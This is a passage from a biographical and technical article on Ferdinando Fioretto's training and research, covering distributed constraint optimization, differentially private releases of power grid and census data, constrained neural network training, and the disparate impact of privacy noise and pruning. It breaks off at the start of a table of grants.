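# Ferdinando Fioretto: Training, Career and Research

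## Doctoral training in constraint reasoning at New Mexico State and Udine, to 2016

Ferdinando (Nando) Fioretto is a computer scientist at the University of Virginia who works on differential privacy, fairness, and machine learning that must obey constraints. The earliest posts in his mid-2025 CV are a research fellowship at the University of Michigan (September 2016 to December 2018) and a postdoctoral position at the Georgia Institute of Technology (September 2018 to December 2019). He was an assistant professor at Syracuse University from January 2020 to July 2023 and moved to Virginia as an assistant professor in August 2023.

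### Constraints, privacy and disparate impact

A constraint is a condition that a solution must satisfy, such as a limit on the power a line can carry. Constraint optimization is the search for the best solution among those that satisfy every constraint. The knapsack problem is a classic case. Item i has value vᵢ and weight wᵢ, the bag holds a total weight W, and the task is to choose how many copies xᵢ of each item to pack:

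maximize Σ vᵢxᵢ subject to Σ wᵢxᵢ ≤ W

Solvers typically alternate two steps, propagation and search. Propagation deletes values that no solution could contain. For example, if 10 kilograms of capacity remain, it rules out a 12-kilogram item without trying it. Search then fixes the value of one variable, propagates again, and backtracks when some variable has no values left. Much of Fioretto's doctoral work extended these techniques to settings in which no single computer has access to the whole problem.

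Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. Let M be a computation that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. M is differentially private with privacy loss ε (epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here Pr is the probability over M's random choices, and e is about 2.718. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can make a result at most about 1.11 times as likely. At ε = 1, the factor is 2.72. Programmers usually meet the limit by adding random noise, and a smaller ε requires more noise and gives more privacy. For a head count, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is about one person at ε = 1 and ten at ε = 0.1.

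Fioretto began working on differential privacy and disparate impact only after his doctorate. Disparate impact occurs when a system causes greater errors or losses for some groups of people than for others. Noise added to data to protect privacy can cause it unintentionally. An error of ten people hardly matters in a city of 100,000, but in a village of 100 it is a tenth of the population and could badly distort a grant based on the count.

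### Degrees, advisers and early work in biology

Fioretto received a first degree in computer science from the University of Parma in 2009 and studied for a master's at New Mexico State University from August 2010 to December 2011. A dual doctorate at New Mexico State and the University of Udine in Italy followed. The CV gives one start date for the doctorate, January 2012. *Exploiting the Structure of Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, Fioretto's September 2014 application to the doctoral consortium of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, where students are paired with senior mentors, gives January 2012 for New Mexico State and January 2013 for Udine. The CV also lists a 2013 doctoral scholarship from Udine, which fits the later date. AAAI published the proposal's abstract, Fioretto (2015), with both universities as affiliations. The finished thesis, Fioretto (2016),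 kept the title. Udine's catalogue dates it 4 April 2016, while the CV puts the end of the doctorate in August.

Fioretto's main adviser was Enrico Pontelli at New Mexico State, and the co-adviser was Agostino Dovier at Udine. Both co-wrote papers with Fioretto from early on, and the first papers were about biology. With Federico Campeotto and Alessandro Dal Palù, the three published a method in 2012 for modeling loops in a protein chain by assembling short fragments, and a constraint solver for flexible protein models in 2013. Protein modeling directly involves constraints because a chain of atoms can take only the shapes its geometry allows.

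Fioretto and Pontelli also worked on gene regulatory networks, which are maps of which genes switch others on or off. Different inference methods often produce different maps from the same data, and the two researchers used constraint programming to combine the predictions. Their paper won the best student paper award at the 2013 conference on Computational Methods in Systems Biology.

By 2014 Fioretto's research had shifted to problems that several agents share. William Yeoh, a specialist in multi-agent systems, often co-authored this work and collaborated with him again years later on court scheduling.

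### Distributed constraint optimization

A distributed constraint optimization problem (DCOP) is a problem in which several agents, each controlling some of the variables, exchange messages to find the choices with the best total cost. Fioretto and Yeoh (2018), in *AI Buzzwords Explained*, set out its parts: a set of agents, a set of variables, a finite list of values for each variable, a set of constraints, and a rule that assigns every variable to exactly one agent. The goal is to minimize

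g(x) = Σₖ fₖ(xᵏ)

where x is a complete choice of values, fₖ is the cost attached to constraint k, and xᵏ is the part of x that this constraint involves. The word "constraint" is a little wider here than in ordinary use. A hard constraint forbids certain combinations, while a soft one only puts a price on them.

Fioretto and Yeoh illustrate a hard constraint with four homes on one street. Each home has an appliance that draws 2 kilowatt-hours when on, and the supplier caps the street at 4. At most two appliances can run at once, so the constraint allows 11 of the 16 on-off combinations.

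Soft constraints need only two homes. Suppose that A and B each run an appliance at 6 pm or 10 pm. Waiting until 10 pm costs A 2 and B 1, and choosing the same hour adds 5, because the combined load strains the supply. The totals are:

| | B at 6 pm | B at 10 pm |
|---|---|---|
| **A at 6 pm** | 5 | 1 |
| **A at 10 pm** | 2 | 8 |

The best plan is A at 6 and B at 10, for a total cost of 1. A central scheduler would find this plan from the table, but the homes can also find it by exchanging messages. The following exchange is a small version of DPOP, an algorithm that Adrian Petcu and Boi Faltings published in 2005 and on which much of Fioretto's thesis builds. B works out its best reply to each choice A might make. If A runs at 6, B does best to run at 10, at a cost of 1. If A runs at 10, B does best to run at 6, at a cost of 0. B sends A these two costs. A adds its own costs, compares 0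 + 1 with 2 + 0, and picks 6 pm. It then tells B, which runs at 10.

This is trivial with two homes, but with 30 homes and two hours there are more than a billion plans. Finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every instance as the problem grows. DPOP needs few messages, but a message may need a number for every combination of several neighbors' choices, so its size can grow exponentially. Other algorithms send small messages but far more of them. Fioretto and Yeoh describe much of the field as a search for methods that trade some solution quality for speed and lighter network use.

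They also give privacy as a reason for the whole approach, since each agent knows only its own variables and the constraints it shares. This protection is weaker than differential privacy. In the example above, A knows about the shared penalty of 5 and can work out from B's message that B's penalty for waiting is exactly 1.

*Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (2016), which Fioretto wrote with his two New Mexico collaborators, Pontelli and Yeoh, surveys the field's models, algorithms and uses. The journal version followed in 2018.

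### The thesis

In *Exploiting the Structure of Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, Fioretto (2016) identified two weaknesses in existing methods. Most assumed that an agent controls a single variable, though a real agent may control dozens. They also made little use of a problem's existing structure, such as hard constraints that rule out most combinations before any search begins. To address these weaknesses, he drew on centralized solvers, which had been developed over decades, and on parallel hardware.

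Researchers had two ways of handling an agent with many variables. They could merge the variables into one, whose list of values grows exponentially, or treat each variable as a separate pseudo-agent, which produces many messages between parts of the same agent. Fioretto, working with Yeoh and Pontelli, instead divided each agent's variables into boundary variables, which share a constraint with another agent, and local variables, which do not. The agents negotiate only over the boundary variables. When the negotiation proposes values for an agent's boundary variables, the agent uses an ordinary solver to find the best values for its local variables and stores the resulting score in a table. In a toy problem with two agents and five variables, the pseudo-agent method took 98 messages between agents and 60 inside them, while the new method took 13 between agents and none inside them. Fioretto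 also proved that the combined method finds the best solution whenever the negotiating algorithm and the local solver each do so.

The clearest test of the idea used weather radar. Fioretto placed simulated radars on a grid, 16 to a controller, and let each point in one of four directions. Storms of varying size and importance appeared at random positions. The controllers had to aim the radars so as to cover the most important weather, with between two and ten controllers in play, a limit of 600 seconds of simulated time, and results averaged over 50 runs. The negotiating algorithm was asynchronous forward bounding, in which agents extend a partial plan in turn and drop it once its estimated cost exceeds that of the best plan so far. These are the times in seconds:

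| Controllers | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, local problems solved on demand | 0.01 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 33 | 42 |
| New method, all local problems solved first | 0.7 | 10 | 28 | 77 | 83 |
| One pseudo-agent per radar | 0.2 | 109 | 178 | timeout | timeout |

The giant-variable method solved none of the instances. With four controllers, the on-demand version was about 500 times faster than the pseudo-agents. Solving every local problem in advance was slower, and with two controllers it was slower even than the old method, because the hard constraints would have ruled out many of those cases. The gain also depends on how self-contained the agents are. In separate tests on random networks, Fioretto found that DPOP ran slower with the new method than without it when every variable was a boundary variable. All the agents were simulated, so the figures measure the algorithms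 and are little guide to how a real radar network would behave.

The second part of the thesis covers the messages that agents exchange in DPOP, which arranges the agents in a tree so that any two that share a constraint lie on the same branch. Branch consistency removes a pair of values for two such agents if no chain of permitted values along the branch connects them. Each agent keeps a grid of ones and zeros that records which of its values are compatible with those of the agent above, multiplies it by the grid that arrives from further up, and passes the result down. In one example, five variables take values from 0 to 3. Three must be equal and smaller than a fourth, which must be smaller than the fifth. Plain DPOP builds a table of 64 entries for the agent at the bottom of the tree, and pruning reduces it to three.

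The benefit showed on larger problems. Fioretto tested the method on assigning radio frequencies to transmitters without interference. With 55 transmitters and a 300-second limit, it solved 51% of the instances that had a solution, while plain DPOP solved 19%. An earlier pruning method, H-DPOP, solved none from 35 transmitters upward.

**Distributed large neighborhood search.** Exact methods eventually run out of time or memory, so the thesis also adapted large neighborhood search, which finds good solutions that may not be the best. The method starts from any complete plan, discards the values of some variables, finds better values for them while the rest stay fixed, and repeats. The 2014 application had proposed this adaptation and cited a book on local search by Pascal Van Hentenryck and Laurent Michel. Fioretto later worked with Van Hentenryck as a postdoctoral researcher.

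In the distributed version, each agent decides whether to keep or discard its own value, and the agents then repair the plan together. They also compute an upper limit on how good any plan could be, so a user can stop the search at any moment and know the plan's largest possible shortfall. On random networks of 200 agents, the reward of the best possible plan was provably at most 1.76 times that of the plan found, compared with 2.88 times for Bounded Max-Sum, a rival method.

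The choice of what to discard mattered a great deal. On schedules with 20 meetings, discarding only those that overlapped led to a valid timetable about 80% of the time, compared with about 12% for discarding at random. The method is therefore more useful to someone who knows the application well than to someone who wants a general-purpose tool.

**Graphics processors.** A graphics processor applies one instruction to many pieces of data at once, which suits DPOP because each row of a DPOP table can be computed without the others. Fioretto found that the graphics-processor version was on average 45 times as fast as ordinary DPOP on random networks, 22 times as fast on networks with a few highly connected hubs, and 124 times as fast on regular grids. Some of the speedup may come from differences in software, since the ordinary version ran in a separate general-purpose framework.

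The method's speed grew much more than the size of the problems it could solve. On random networks, ordinary DPOP timed out at 20 variables and the accelerated version at 25. Each variable had five possible values, so adding one to a table made the table five times larger, and a 45-fold speedup allowed for only two or three more. The gain was much larger on grids, whose tables stay smaller. There the accelerated version handled 100 variables, while ordinary DPOP failed from 36 upwards.

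Fioretto then used the processors in the radar chapter's decomposition, where each agent drew random samples of its local problem in parallel. On a simulated network of 500 buildings that generate, use and trade electricity, one version came within 0.01% of the best cost in 0.03 seconds, while DPOP took 70 seconds.

### The dissertation prize

The thesis won the Marco Cadoli prize of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence. University of Brescia's *Awarded to* (2023), a notice about a later winner, describes the prize as an annual award for the best doctoral thesis in the field in Italy. The CV's prize entry gives the thesis a longer title than the Udine version has, ending "with Applications in Smart Grids", and Fioretto and Yeoh cite the New Mexico State version under that longer title.

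The best-supported year for the prize is 2017, which appears in both the CV's list of honors and the author note to Fioretto and Yeoh's article, published only months later. Any source that gives 2018 may be using the date of a publication that came with the award. AIxIA's rules for a recent round, *Bando premi AIIA 2025* (2024), require winners to submit an article on their work to the journal *Intelligenza Artificiale* by the following January. If the same rule applied in 2017, it would explain Fioretto and Dovier's *Distributed multi-agent optimization for smart grids and home automation* (2018), which researchr lists with Pontelli as third author. The article reviews the thesis's decomposition and its use of graphics processors, then applies them to two problems in electricity supply: setting generator output together with customers' demand, and scheduling appliances across a group of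 homes to lower the evening peak.

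## Postdoctoral work with Pascal Van Hentenryck, 2016 to 2019

After his doctorate, Fioretto worked for more than three years with Pascal Van Hentenryck. According to his Georgia Tech faculty profile, Van Hentenryck's earlier work includes CHIP, the foundation of modern constraint programming systems, and the optimization language OPL, now an IBM product. He took up a chair at the University of Michigan in 2016 and another at Georgia Tech in 2018.

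Fioretto's CV lists his Michigan fellowship in industrial and operations engineering and his Georgia Tech post in the School of Industrial and Systems Engineering. The two posts overlap from September to December 2018. Van Hentenryck moved to the same Georgia Tech school at about that time. *ISyE Welcomes Pascal Van Hentenryck* (2018), dated 5 November, announced his arrival. Fioretto very likely followed him from Michigan, but this is an inference, since the announcement does not mention Fioretto. By January 2019 the two had written a paper with Terrence Mak on which all three gave the Georgia Tech school as their address.

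In 2017, the year after he began the postdoc, Fioretto's conference papers were still all about distributed constraint optimization, and William Yeoh co-authored every one. His first papers with Van Hentenryck date from 2018. One is about releasing power grid test cases privately, and the other, with Chansoo Lee, is about private mobility data.

### From constraints to privacy

The random noise used for differential privacy can break rules that the data must obey. A count may fall below zero, county figures may stop adding up to the state total, or a power grid may no longer be able to serve its customers. Fioretto and Van Hentenryck treated the repair as a constraint problem. If x is the true data and x̃ the noisy version, their method releases the dataset x̂ that solves

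minimize ‖x̂ − x̃‖² subject to every publicly known rule

where ‖·‖ is the distance between two datasets. This is a form of post-processing, which means any change made to the noisy data afterwards, such as replacing negative counts with zero. Post-processing cannot weaken the privacy guarantee as long as it uses only the noisy data and public facts.

The repair also has limited power to do harm. The true data obey the rules, so they are one of the candidates, and x̂ must be at least as close to x̃ as x is. It follows that

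‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖x̂ − x̃‖ + ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ 2‖x̃ − x‖

At worst, then, the repair doubles the error that the noise introduced.

### Power grid data

Researchers need realistic grid data to test methods for optimal power flow, the problem of choosing generator outputs that meet demand at least cost within the grid's physical limits. Grid operators are reluctant to publish their data because it could reveal business secrets or help a saboteur. In *Differential Privacy for Power Grid Obfuscation*, Fioretto, Mak and Van Hentenryck (2019) proposed a way to release a network while hiding the electrical properties of its lines. ARPA-E, a US energy research agency, partly funded the work.

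The privacy guarantee here covers the values of lines, not people. Two networks count as neighbors if they differ only in one line's conductance, a measure of how easily current passes, and by no more than an amount α. An observer therefore has trouble telling a line's true value from others within α of it, but can still tell a very large line from a very small one. The method has three steps:

1. Add random noise, with an average size of 3α/ε, to the conductance of every line. Work out the line's other main property, its susceptance, from the ratio between the two, which manufacturers publish.
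2. Compute the average of each property at each voltage level, again with noise.
3. Find the line values closest to the noisy ones for which the full alternating-current (AC) equations have a solution within the grid's limits. The values must also stay near the averages from step 2, and the cost of generation must stay within a chosen fraction β of the original cost.

The 3 in the noise formula is there because the method makes three noisy releases and divides ε among them.

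To see whether the third step was necessary, the team added noise alone to standard test networks, 100 times per setting, with ε = 1. A bus is a connection point in the grid. The table gives the share of noisy networks that still had a workable power flow:

| Network | α = 0.001 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 buses | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| 39 buses | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 57 buses | 100% | 61% | 0% |
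| 118 buses | 100% | 47% | 0% |

With the repair step, every network worked except for one 118-bus case. Producing a network took less than a minute.

The team then simulated an attacker who can cut 5, 10 or 15% of the lines and picks those that carry the most power in the released data. When the attacker had the true data and cut 5% of the lines in the 39-bus network, the operator could restore almost no demand. When the attacker had the altered data, the operator could restore much more, and at high α the attacker did little better than someone cutting lines at random. But this attacker's strategy was simple, and Fioretto and colleagues left more sophisticated ones to later work.

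The repair step guarantees only that some workable plan has roughly the original cost, and the released networks often allowed a cheaper one. The team also tried an extended version that had to fit the grid at several levels of demand, but with enough levels, the released network revealed the original's weak points. With seven or more, an attacker using the released 39-bus network chose up to 90% of the same lines as one with the true data.

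### Census counts

Census data have simpler rules but far more numbers to repair. Fioretto and Van Hentenryck presented a first method at a 2019 constraint programming conference, and *Differential Privacy of Hierarchical Census Data* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Zhu, 2020) extended it. The aim was to publish the number of households of each size in every county, every state and the whole country. These counts must be non-negative whole numbers. County counts must add up to their state's count, and state counts to the national count. The total number of households, which is public, must be correct at every level.

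In the paper's small example, Georgia has two one-person households and New York has one, for a national count of three. Noise changes the counts to 3 for Georgia, 0 for New York and 2 for the country, so the states no longer add up to the national count. Raising the national count to 3 restores the sum at a squared distance of 1. Lowering Georgia to 2 would give the same distance, and the public total, which links households of all sizes, can break such ties. The example uses the first correction, which makes the counts consistent and the national figure correct but leaves each state off by one.

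Standard solvers were too slow to do this for a whole country. Allowing fractions and rounding at the end is faster, but the rounding breaks the sums again. Fioretto and colleagues used a dynamic programming method that closely resembles the DPOP algorithm from the thesis. For each county, the method lists every possible count with its squared distance from the noisy one. It merges the county tables into state tables and the state tables into a national one, picks the best national figure, and works back down. The merging is quick because, in every table, the squared distance rises more and more steeply on both sides of its lowest point. To raise a state's count by one, the method only has to find the county where one more household adds the least squared distance.

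They also halved the noise by using running totals, such as the number of households with at most two people, instead of a separate count for each household size. When someone leaves a three-person household, the count of three-person households falls by one and the count of two-person households rises by one, so the noise has to cover two changes, whereas only one running total changes.

The main test used 117.6 million households and other residences with 305 million people. The larger sizes were partly simulated, because the 2010 census had lumped them together. The comparison included TopDown, the algorithm that the US Census Bureau was preparing for the 2020 census. These are the total errors at ε = 1, averaged over 30 runs:

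| Method | Nation | States | Counties | Sums that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow fractions, then round | 40,700 | 39,200 | 130,000 | 1,989 |
| TopDown | 500 | 4,600 | 127,200 | 0 |
| Running totals with exact repair | under 50 | 1,700 | 86,900 | 0 |

The exact method beat TopDown at every level and at all three privacy settings in the test. However, an earlier, approximate version of the team's method had about 9% less error for counties at ε = 0.1. The test covered only household sizes, while the Bureau has to publish many other kinds of table.

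Solutions to the problem can still be improved. Fioretto returned to it with Joonhyuk Ko and Juba Ziani in *Optimal Allocation of Privacy Budget on Hierarchical Data Release* (2025), which studies how to divide the privacy loss among levels. *Denoising the US Census* (2026) cites that paper and uses the noisy measurements that the Bureau has since published from the 2020 census.

### The Lagrangian dual method

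The other main project of these years used constraints to train neural networks and did not involve privacy. Grid operators typically update generator schedules every five minutes. Solving the full AC version of optimal power flow can be too slow for that, so many use a linear approximation called the DC model, which ignores part of the physics and assumes every voltage is at its standard value. In *Predicting AC Optimal Power Flows*, Fioretto, Mak and Van Hentenryck (2019) trained neural networks to predict the full AC solution directly from customers' demand. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020 and is an early example of constrained optimization learning, a field that includes training neural networks to solve optimization problems.

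An ordinary network learns to imitate past solutions and has no reason to respect the physics when it is slightly wrong. The team therefore added a penalty for each constraint c:

loss = prediction error + Σ λ_c ν_c

Here ν_c is the size of the violation, which is zero when the prediction satisfies the constraint, and λ_c is the weight of the penalty. Setting the weights by hand is difficult, since a grid has many constraints of different kinds. The Lagrangian dual method adjusts them during training. After each pass through the data, it applies the update

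λ_c ← λ_c + ρ ν_c

with a step size ρ of 0.01. If predictions overload a line by 5 units on average, the weight on that limit rises by 0.05, and it keeps rising for as long as the overload lasts. Once the predictions respect the limit, the weight stays where it is.

The networks also received a solved earlier state of the same grid, with total demand within 1% of the new one. The team tested the approach on ten grids with 14 to 300 buses, varying demand by up to 20% in either direction. The results for the largest grid separate the effects of the two ideas. These are the average prediction errors:

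| Training | Generator power | Voltage | Flow on lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.08% | 28% | 125% |
| Fixed penalties | 0.09% | 15% | 34% |
| Rising penalties | 0.05% | 11% | 28% |
| Fixed penalties and an earlier state | 0.02% | 3.1% | 27% |
| Rising penalties and an earlier state | 0.01% | 0.06% | 1.1% |

Neither idea was enough alone on this grid. On the 118-bus grid, most of the improvement came from using the earlier state, which reduced the error in line flows to 0.66% with fixed penalties. Rising penalties reduced it only a little further, to 0.46%.

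Fioretto and colleagues measured constraint violations by how far a prediction had to move to reach the nearest workable solution. Averaged over the ten grids, the full method's predictions had to move by 0.02% in generator power and 0.2% in voltage, compared with 0.8% and 2.4% for the DC model and 1% and 36% for the imitation-only network. Small violations remained because a penalty discourages violations without ruling them out. Fioretto and colleagues suggest that such accuracy may make a final repair unnecessary, but that seems optimistic for the 89-bus grid, where voltages still had to move by 1.2%.

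After repair, the plans differed in cost from the best possible plan by an average of 0.21%, compared with 4.57% for the DC model. The predictions were more than 10,000 times faster than solving the full problem, not counting the repair. On the 300-bus grid, a full solution took 8 seconds and a prediction took about a ten-thousandth of a second, but a comparable repair, starting from the earlier state, took 1.5 seconds. An operator who insisted on a guaranteed workable plan would therefore have lost most of the gain in speed.

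In January 2020, *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* extended the method beyond power grids. One new use was training networks whose decisions do not discriminate between groups. Fioretto took up this concern at Syracuse, along with the unequal harm that privacy noise can cause.

### Collaborators and awards

Mak co-wrote most of the work on grids and was first author of *Privacy-Preserving Obfuscation for Distributed Power Systems* (2019), with Fioretto and Van Hentenryck. Keyu Zhu, the third author of the census paper, was at Georgia Tech and later worked with Fioretto and Van Hentenryck on how post-processing can bias private data. Lesia Mitridati worked with the two on privacy in gas and electricity markets.

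Two of the joint papers won best paper awards from *IEEE Transactions on Power Systems*. The 2021 award went to "Privacy-Preserving Power System Obfuscation: A Bilevel Optimization Approach" by Mak, Fioretto, Lyndon Shi and Van Hentenryck. Shi had been an undergraduate at Michigan. According to Fioretto's CV, the journal chose seven papers from those it published between 2018 and 2020.

The 2022 award, one of eight for papers from 2019 to 2021, went to work led by Vladimir Dvorkin, with Pierre Pinson and Jalal Kazempour as the other co-authors. *Differentially Private Optimal Power Flow for Distribution Grids* (Dvorkin, Fioretto and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that is meant to stop anyone who sees a local grid's currents and voltages from working out how much power a customer uses. The method decides in advance how each generator and voltage should respond to the noise, instead of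 adding noise first and repairing the result later, and it requires the grid's limits to hold with a high, preset probability. The paper came out in April 2020, three months after Fioretto started at Syracuse. The same five authors had another paper on private optimization at an IEEE conference in Rio de Janeiro in December 2025.

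## Syracuse University, the NSF CAREER award and the unequal effects of privacy, 2020 to 2023

In January 2020 Fioretto started his first faculty job, in electrical engineering and computer science at Syracuse University. Cuong Tran joined him as a doctoral student that spring and three years later became his first doctoral graduate, with a dissertation on how privacy and fairness interact. Tran was briefly a postdoc with Fioretto before joining Amazon as a research scientist.

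Fioretto's work with Van Hentenryck had mostly been about making noisy data usable. At Syracuse, he and Tran studied who was affected by the errors that remained.

### Private data and public decisions

In *Fair Decision Making Using Privacy-Protected Data*, Pujol, Hay and colleagues (2019) had simulated two real decisions that rely on US census data and found that strong privacy could hurt some groups more than others. Tran, Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Zhiyan Yao set out to explain why in *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens*, published at the IJCAI artificial intelligence conference in 2021. Yao was visiting Syracuse from Nanjing University of Science and Technology. Fioretto, Tran and Van Hentenryck (2021) gave the proofs in an extended version under the same title.

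In their setting, an agency adds noise to its counts and publishes them, and officials put the noisy counts into a fixed formula. The bias for district i is

Bᵢ = E[Pᵢ(x̃)] − Pᵢ(x)

where Pᵢ(x) is what the district receives under the true counts x, x̃ is the noisy version, and E is the average over all the noise the agency might have drawn. A release is α-fair if no two districts' biases differ by more than α. For a yes-or-no decision, the team used the size of the bias without its sign, which equals the chance of a wrong decision.

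A district that is equally likely to lose or gain $10,000 has a bias of zero by this measure, even though a loss may hurt it badly in the year it happens.

Yes-or-no rules are the simplest case. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that aid goes to districts with at least 100 eligible children, and that the published count carries Laplace noise, the standard kind, with a scale of 10. For a head count, this corresponds to ε = 0.1. The chance that the noise lowers a count by more than d is ½e^(−d/10), which gives:

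| True number of children | Chance of losing the aid |
|---|---|
| 105 | 30% |
| 110 | 18% |
| 150 | 0.3% |

Every district gets the same amount of noise, but nearly all the harm falls on those just above the line. Districts just below it benefit. One with 95 children, for example, has a 30% chance of receiving aid it does not qualify for. Fioretto and colleagues proved that the gap between two districts under such a rule cannot exceed 0.5, because noise symmetric around zero gives even a district exactly on the line a 50% chance of the right answer.

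Their real example was the rule that decides which US jurisdictions must provide ballots and voter registration in a minority language. In the paper's version, one way for a jurisdiction to qualify is for more than 5% of the language's speakers to have limited English. In two Texas counties, Loving and Terrell, 4 of 80 speakers and 30 of 600 speakers have limited English, respectively. Both shares are exactly 5%, but miscounting one person with limited English changes Loving's share by 1.25 percentage points and Terrell's by only 0.17.

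Rules that combine several conditions can widen the gaps. Suppose a county must meet two conditions to receive a benefit, and noise independently reverses the result of each 10% of the time. A county that meets both then loses the benefit 19% of the time, while a county that meets neither gains it 1% of the time.

### School funding

Title I is a US program that supports schools with many children from poor families. Its basic grants, about $6.5 billion in the paper, go to districts in proportion to their number of eligible children:

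share of district i = aᵢxᵢ / Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ

Here xᵢ is the number of eligible children and aᵢ is a weight for spending per student. The noise in each count averages zero, but the districts' shares are still wrong on average because calculating them involves division. For example, 100 divided by 10 is 10. If noise changes the divisor to 5 or 15 with equal probability, the divisor still averages 10, but the results are 20 and 6.7, which average 13.3.

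The main theorem ties the bias to the curvature of the formula:

Bᵢ ≈ ½ · Var(η) · Tr(Hᵢ)

Var(η) is the variance of the noise. Hᵢ is the table of second derivatives of district i's share, and Tr(Hᵢ) is the sum of its diagonal entries, which measure how sharply the share bends as each count changes. (The published derivation also multiplies by the number of districts, apparently by mistake.) A straight-line formula has zero curvature and therefore zero bias, but if the formula bends by different amounts for different districts, their biases differ. In a 2024 talk, Fioretto said that the "shape" of the decision problem determines how unfair the outcomes are.

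Agencies often replace negative counts with zero, which adds another bias. It raises the average published count by (λ/2)e^(−x/λ), where λ is the scale of the noise and x is the true count. At a scale of 10, the count for a district with 5 eligible children rises by about 3 on average, while the count for a district with 100 barely changes. Because the total budget is fixed, this leaves less money for larger districts. In the team's simulation of New York, small districts typically received too much and large ones too little, by up to $42,000. Replacing negative counts is the likely cause, since with equal weights the curvature alone would slightly favor districts of above-average size.

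The team's national data covered 16,441 districts. Fioretto and colleagues reported these average misallocations:

| Privacy loss ε | Average noise in a head count | Average misallocation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 children | $43,281 |
| 0.01 | 100 children | $4,328 |
| 0.1 | 10 children | $866 |

The largest figure comes from an extreme setting, in which the noise would overwhelm the count of any small district. The dollar amounts are also hard to reconcile with the theorem, which implies that the bias should fall a hundredfold each time ε rises tenfold. The amounts fall only tenfold and then fivefold, so they are best read as rough magnitudes.

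For Title I, the team proposed that the agency use half of ε to publish the weighted total and half to publish the district counts. Officials would then divide by the published total instead of adding up the noisy counts, so each share would depend linearly on its own count. In simulations with 10,000 draws of noise, this removed nearly all the difference in bias and left the typical error about the same. It does not undo the effect of replacing negative counts with zero, for which the team proposed a separate correction. Choosing the strength of that correction may require the true data, and the team left a private way of choosing it to later work.

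In *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*, Steed and colleagues later compared privacy noise with the errors already in census-based data. They found that the existing errors misallocate much more education money and particularly disadvantage marginalized groups, and that privacy noise adds slightly to this harm. They also found that changing the funding policy could reduce both kinds of harm, which fits the Syracuse team's emphasis on the formula. In *Technical Comment on "Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy"*, Cui, Gong and colleagues objected to the statistical method behind the comparison, so the exact size of the difference is in some doubt.

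In a 2022 interview with New Mexico State, his former university, Fioretto said that algorithms can learn bias from past human decisions. His group had found, he said, that errors caused by privacy noise can "exacerbate the existing bias toward minorities" (Brinegar, 2022, *NMSU alumnus gains international recognition for research on privacy and fairness*). The Title I results do not show this directly, because they concern the size of districts, not who lives in them. The group's machine learning research gives the claim more support.

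### Private training

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters step by step to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors. Each training example contributes a gradient, which has a direction and a size and influences how the parameters change. In the 2021 paper *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, Tran, Dinh and Fioretto examined how two private training methods affect accuracy for different groups. My Dinh was another of Fioretto's doctoral students.

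One method, output perturbation, trains the network as usual and then adds noise to its parameters. As with school funding, the effect on each group depends on curvature. To a first approximation, the noise raises a group's average loss by half the noise's variance times the curvature of that group's loss, so the same noise does more harm to a group whose loss rises steeply when the parameters change.

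The other method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent, adds noise at every step. It also limits each person's influence by clipping gradients, which means reducing any pull stronger than a set limit to that limit. In an invented example, nine people each pull a parameter up with strength 1, and a tenth pulls it down with strength 9. The pulls balance, so the parameter stays where it is. With a limit of 1, the tenth person's pull shrinks to 1 and the parameter moves up with a net strength of 8, so clipping favors the majority here even before the method adds noise.

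*Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022), which cites the Syracuse work, narrowed the explanation by tracing the unequal harm mainly to the way clipping changes the direction of the combined gradient, as in the example above. This supports the finding that private training can harm groups unequally, but it makes clipping more important to address than noise.

*Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022), which Fioretto wrote with Tran, Keyu Zhu and Van Hentenryck, reviews research on when privacy and fairness conflict and when they align.

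### Pruning

Pruning shrinks a trained network by deleting its least important parameters so that it can run on a small device such as a security camera. It has nothing to do with privacy, but it also disturbs the parameters, and the group analyzed it in much the same way. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, defined a group's excessive loss R as the rise in its loss after pruning and proved that

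R ≤ g·d + ½·h·d² + smaller terms

where d is the distance between the full and pruned parameters, g is the strength of the group's average gradient in the full network, and h is the greatest curvature of the group's loss. The distance d is the same for everyone, so any difference between the groups' limits has to come from g and h.

Minorities tend to have a larger g because the pulls of all the examples balance when training ends. If 90% of the examples are in one group and 10% in another, the smaller group's average pull must be nine times as strong as the larger group's to cancel it. This is exact for two groups but only a tendency for more, because the pulls can then cancel in many ways. The formula also gives only an upper limit on the damage, so a group with a high limit may still lose little.

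The experiments suggest that the tendency is real. Tran and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to classify the ethnicity of faces in the UTKFace dataset. They then deleted growing shares of its smallest parameters and averaged the results over 10 runs. Accuracy on white faces, which made up 42% of the data, held steady or rose at heavy pruning. Accuracy on the smallest group, labeled "Others" and making up 7% of the data, was already lower before pruning and fell sharply as pruning increased.

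The proposed fix penalizes differences between groups during training, both in gradient strength and in how close their examples lie to the boundary between two answers. Tran and colleagues reported that it removed much of the disparity. Researchers had already observed that pruning could harm some groups more than others, so the main contribution was the explanation. Tran and colleagues also cited concurrent work by another team that found a similar pattern, in which pruning helped the classes a network already recognized well and hurt the others. The NeurIPS machine learning conference chose the Syracuse paper as a spotlight, a distinction given to about 3% of submissions, according to Fioretto's CV.

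### The CAREER award and constrained optimization learning

The National Science Foundation (NSF) gives CAREER awards to promising early-career faculty. Fioretto's was for "End-to-end Constrained Optimization Learning", and the CV gives its value as $515,403 and its term as March 2022 to February 2027. It funds his optimization research. The fairness research had separate grants, including another from the NSF. These are the main external grants and gifts of the Syracuse years, with the dates in the CV:

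| Funder | Amount | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
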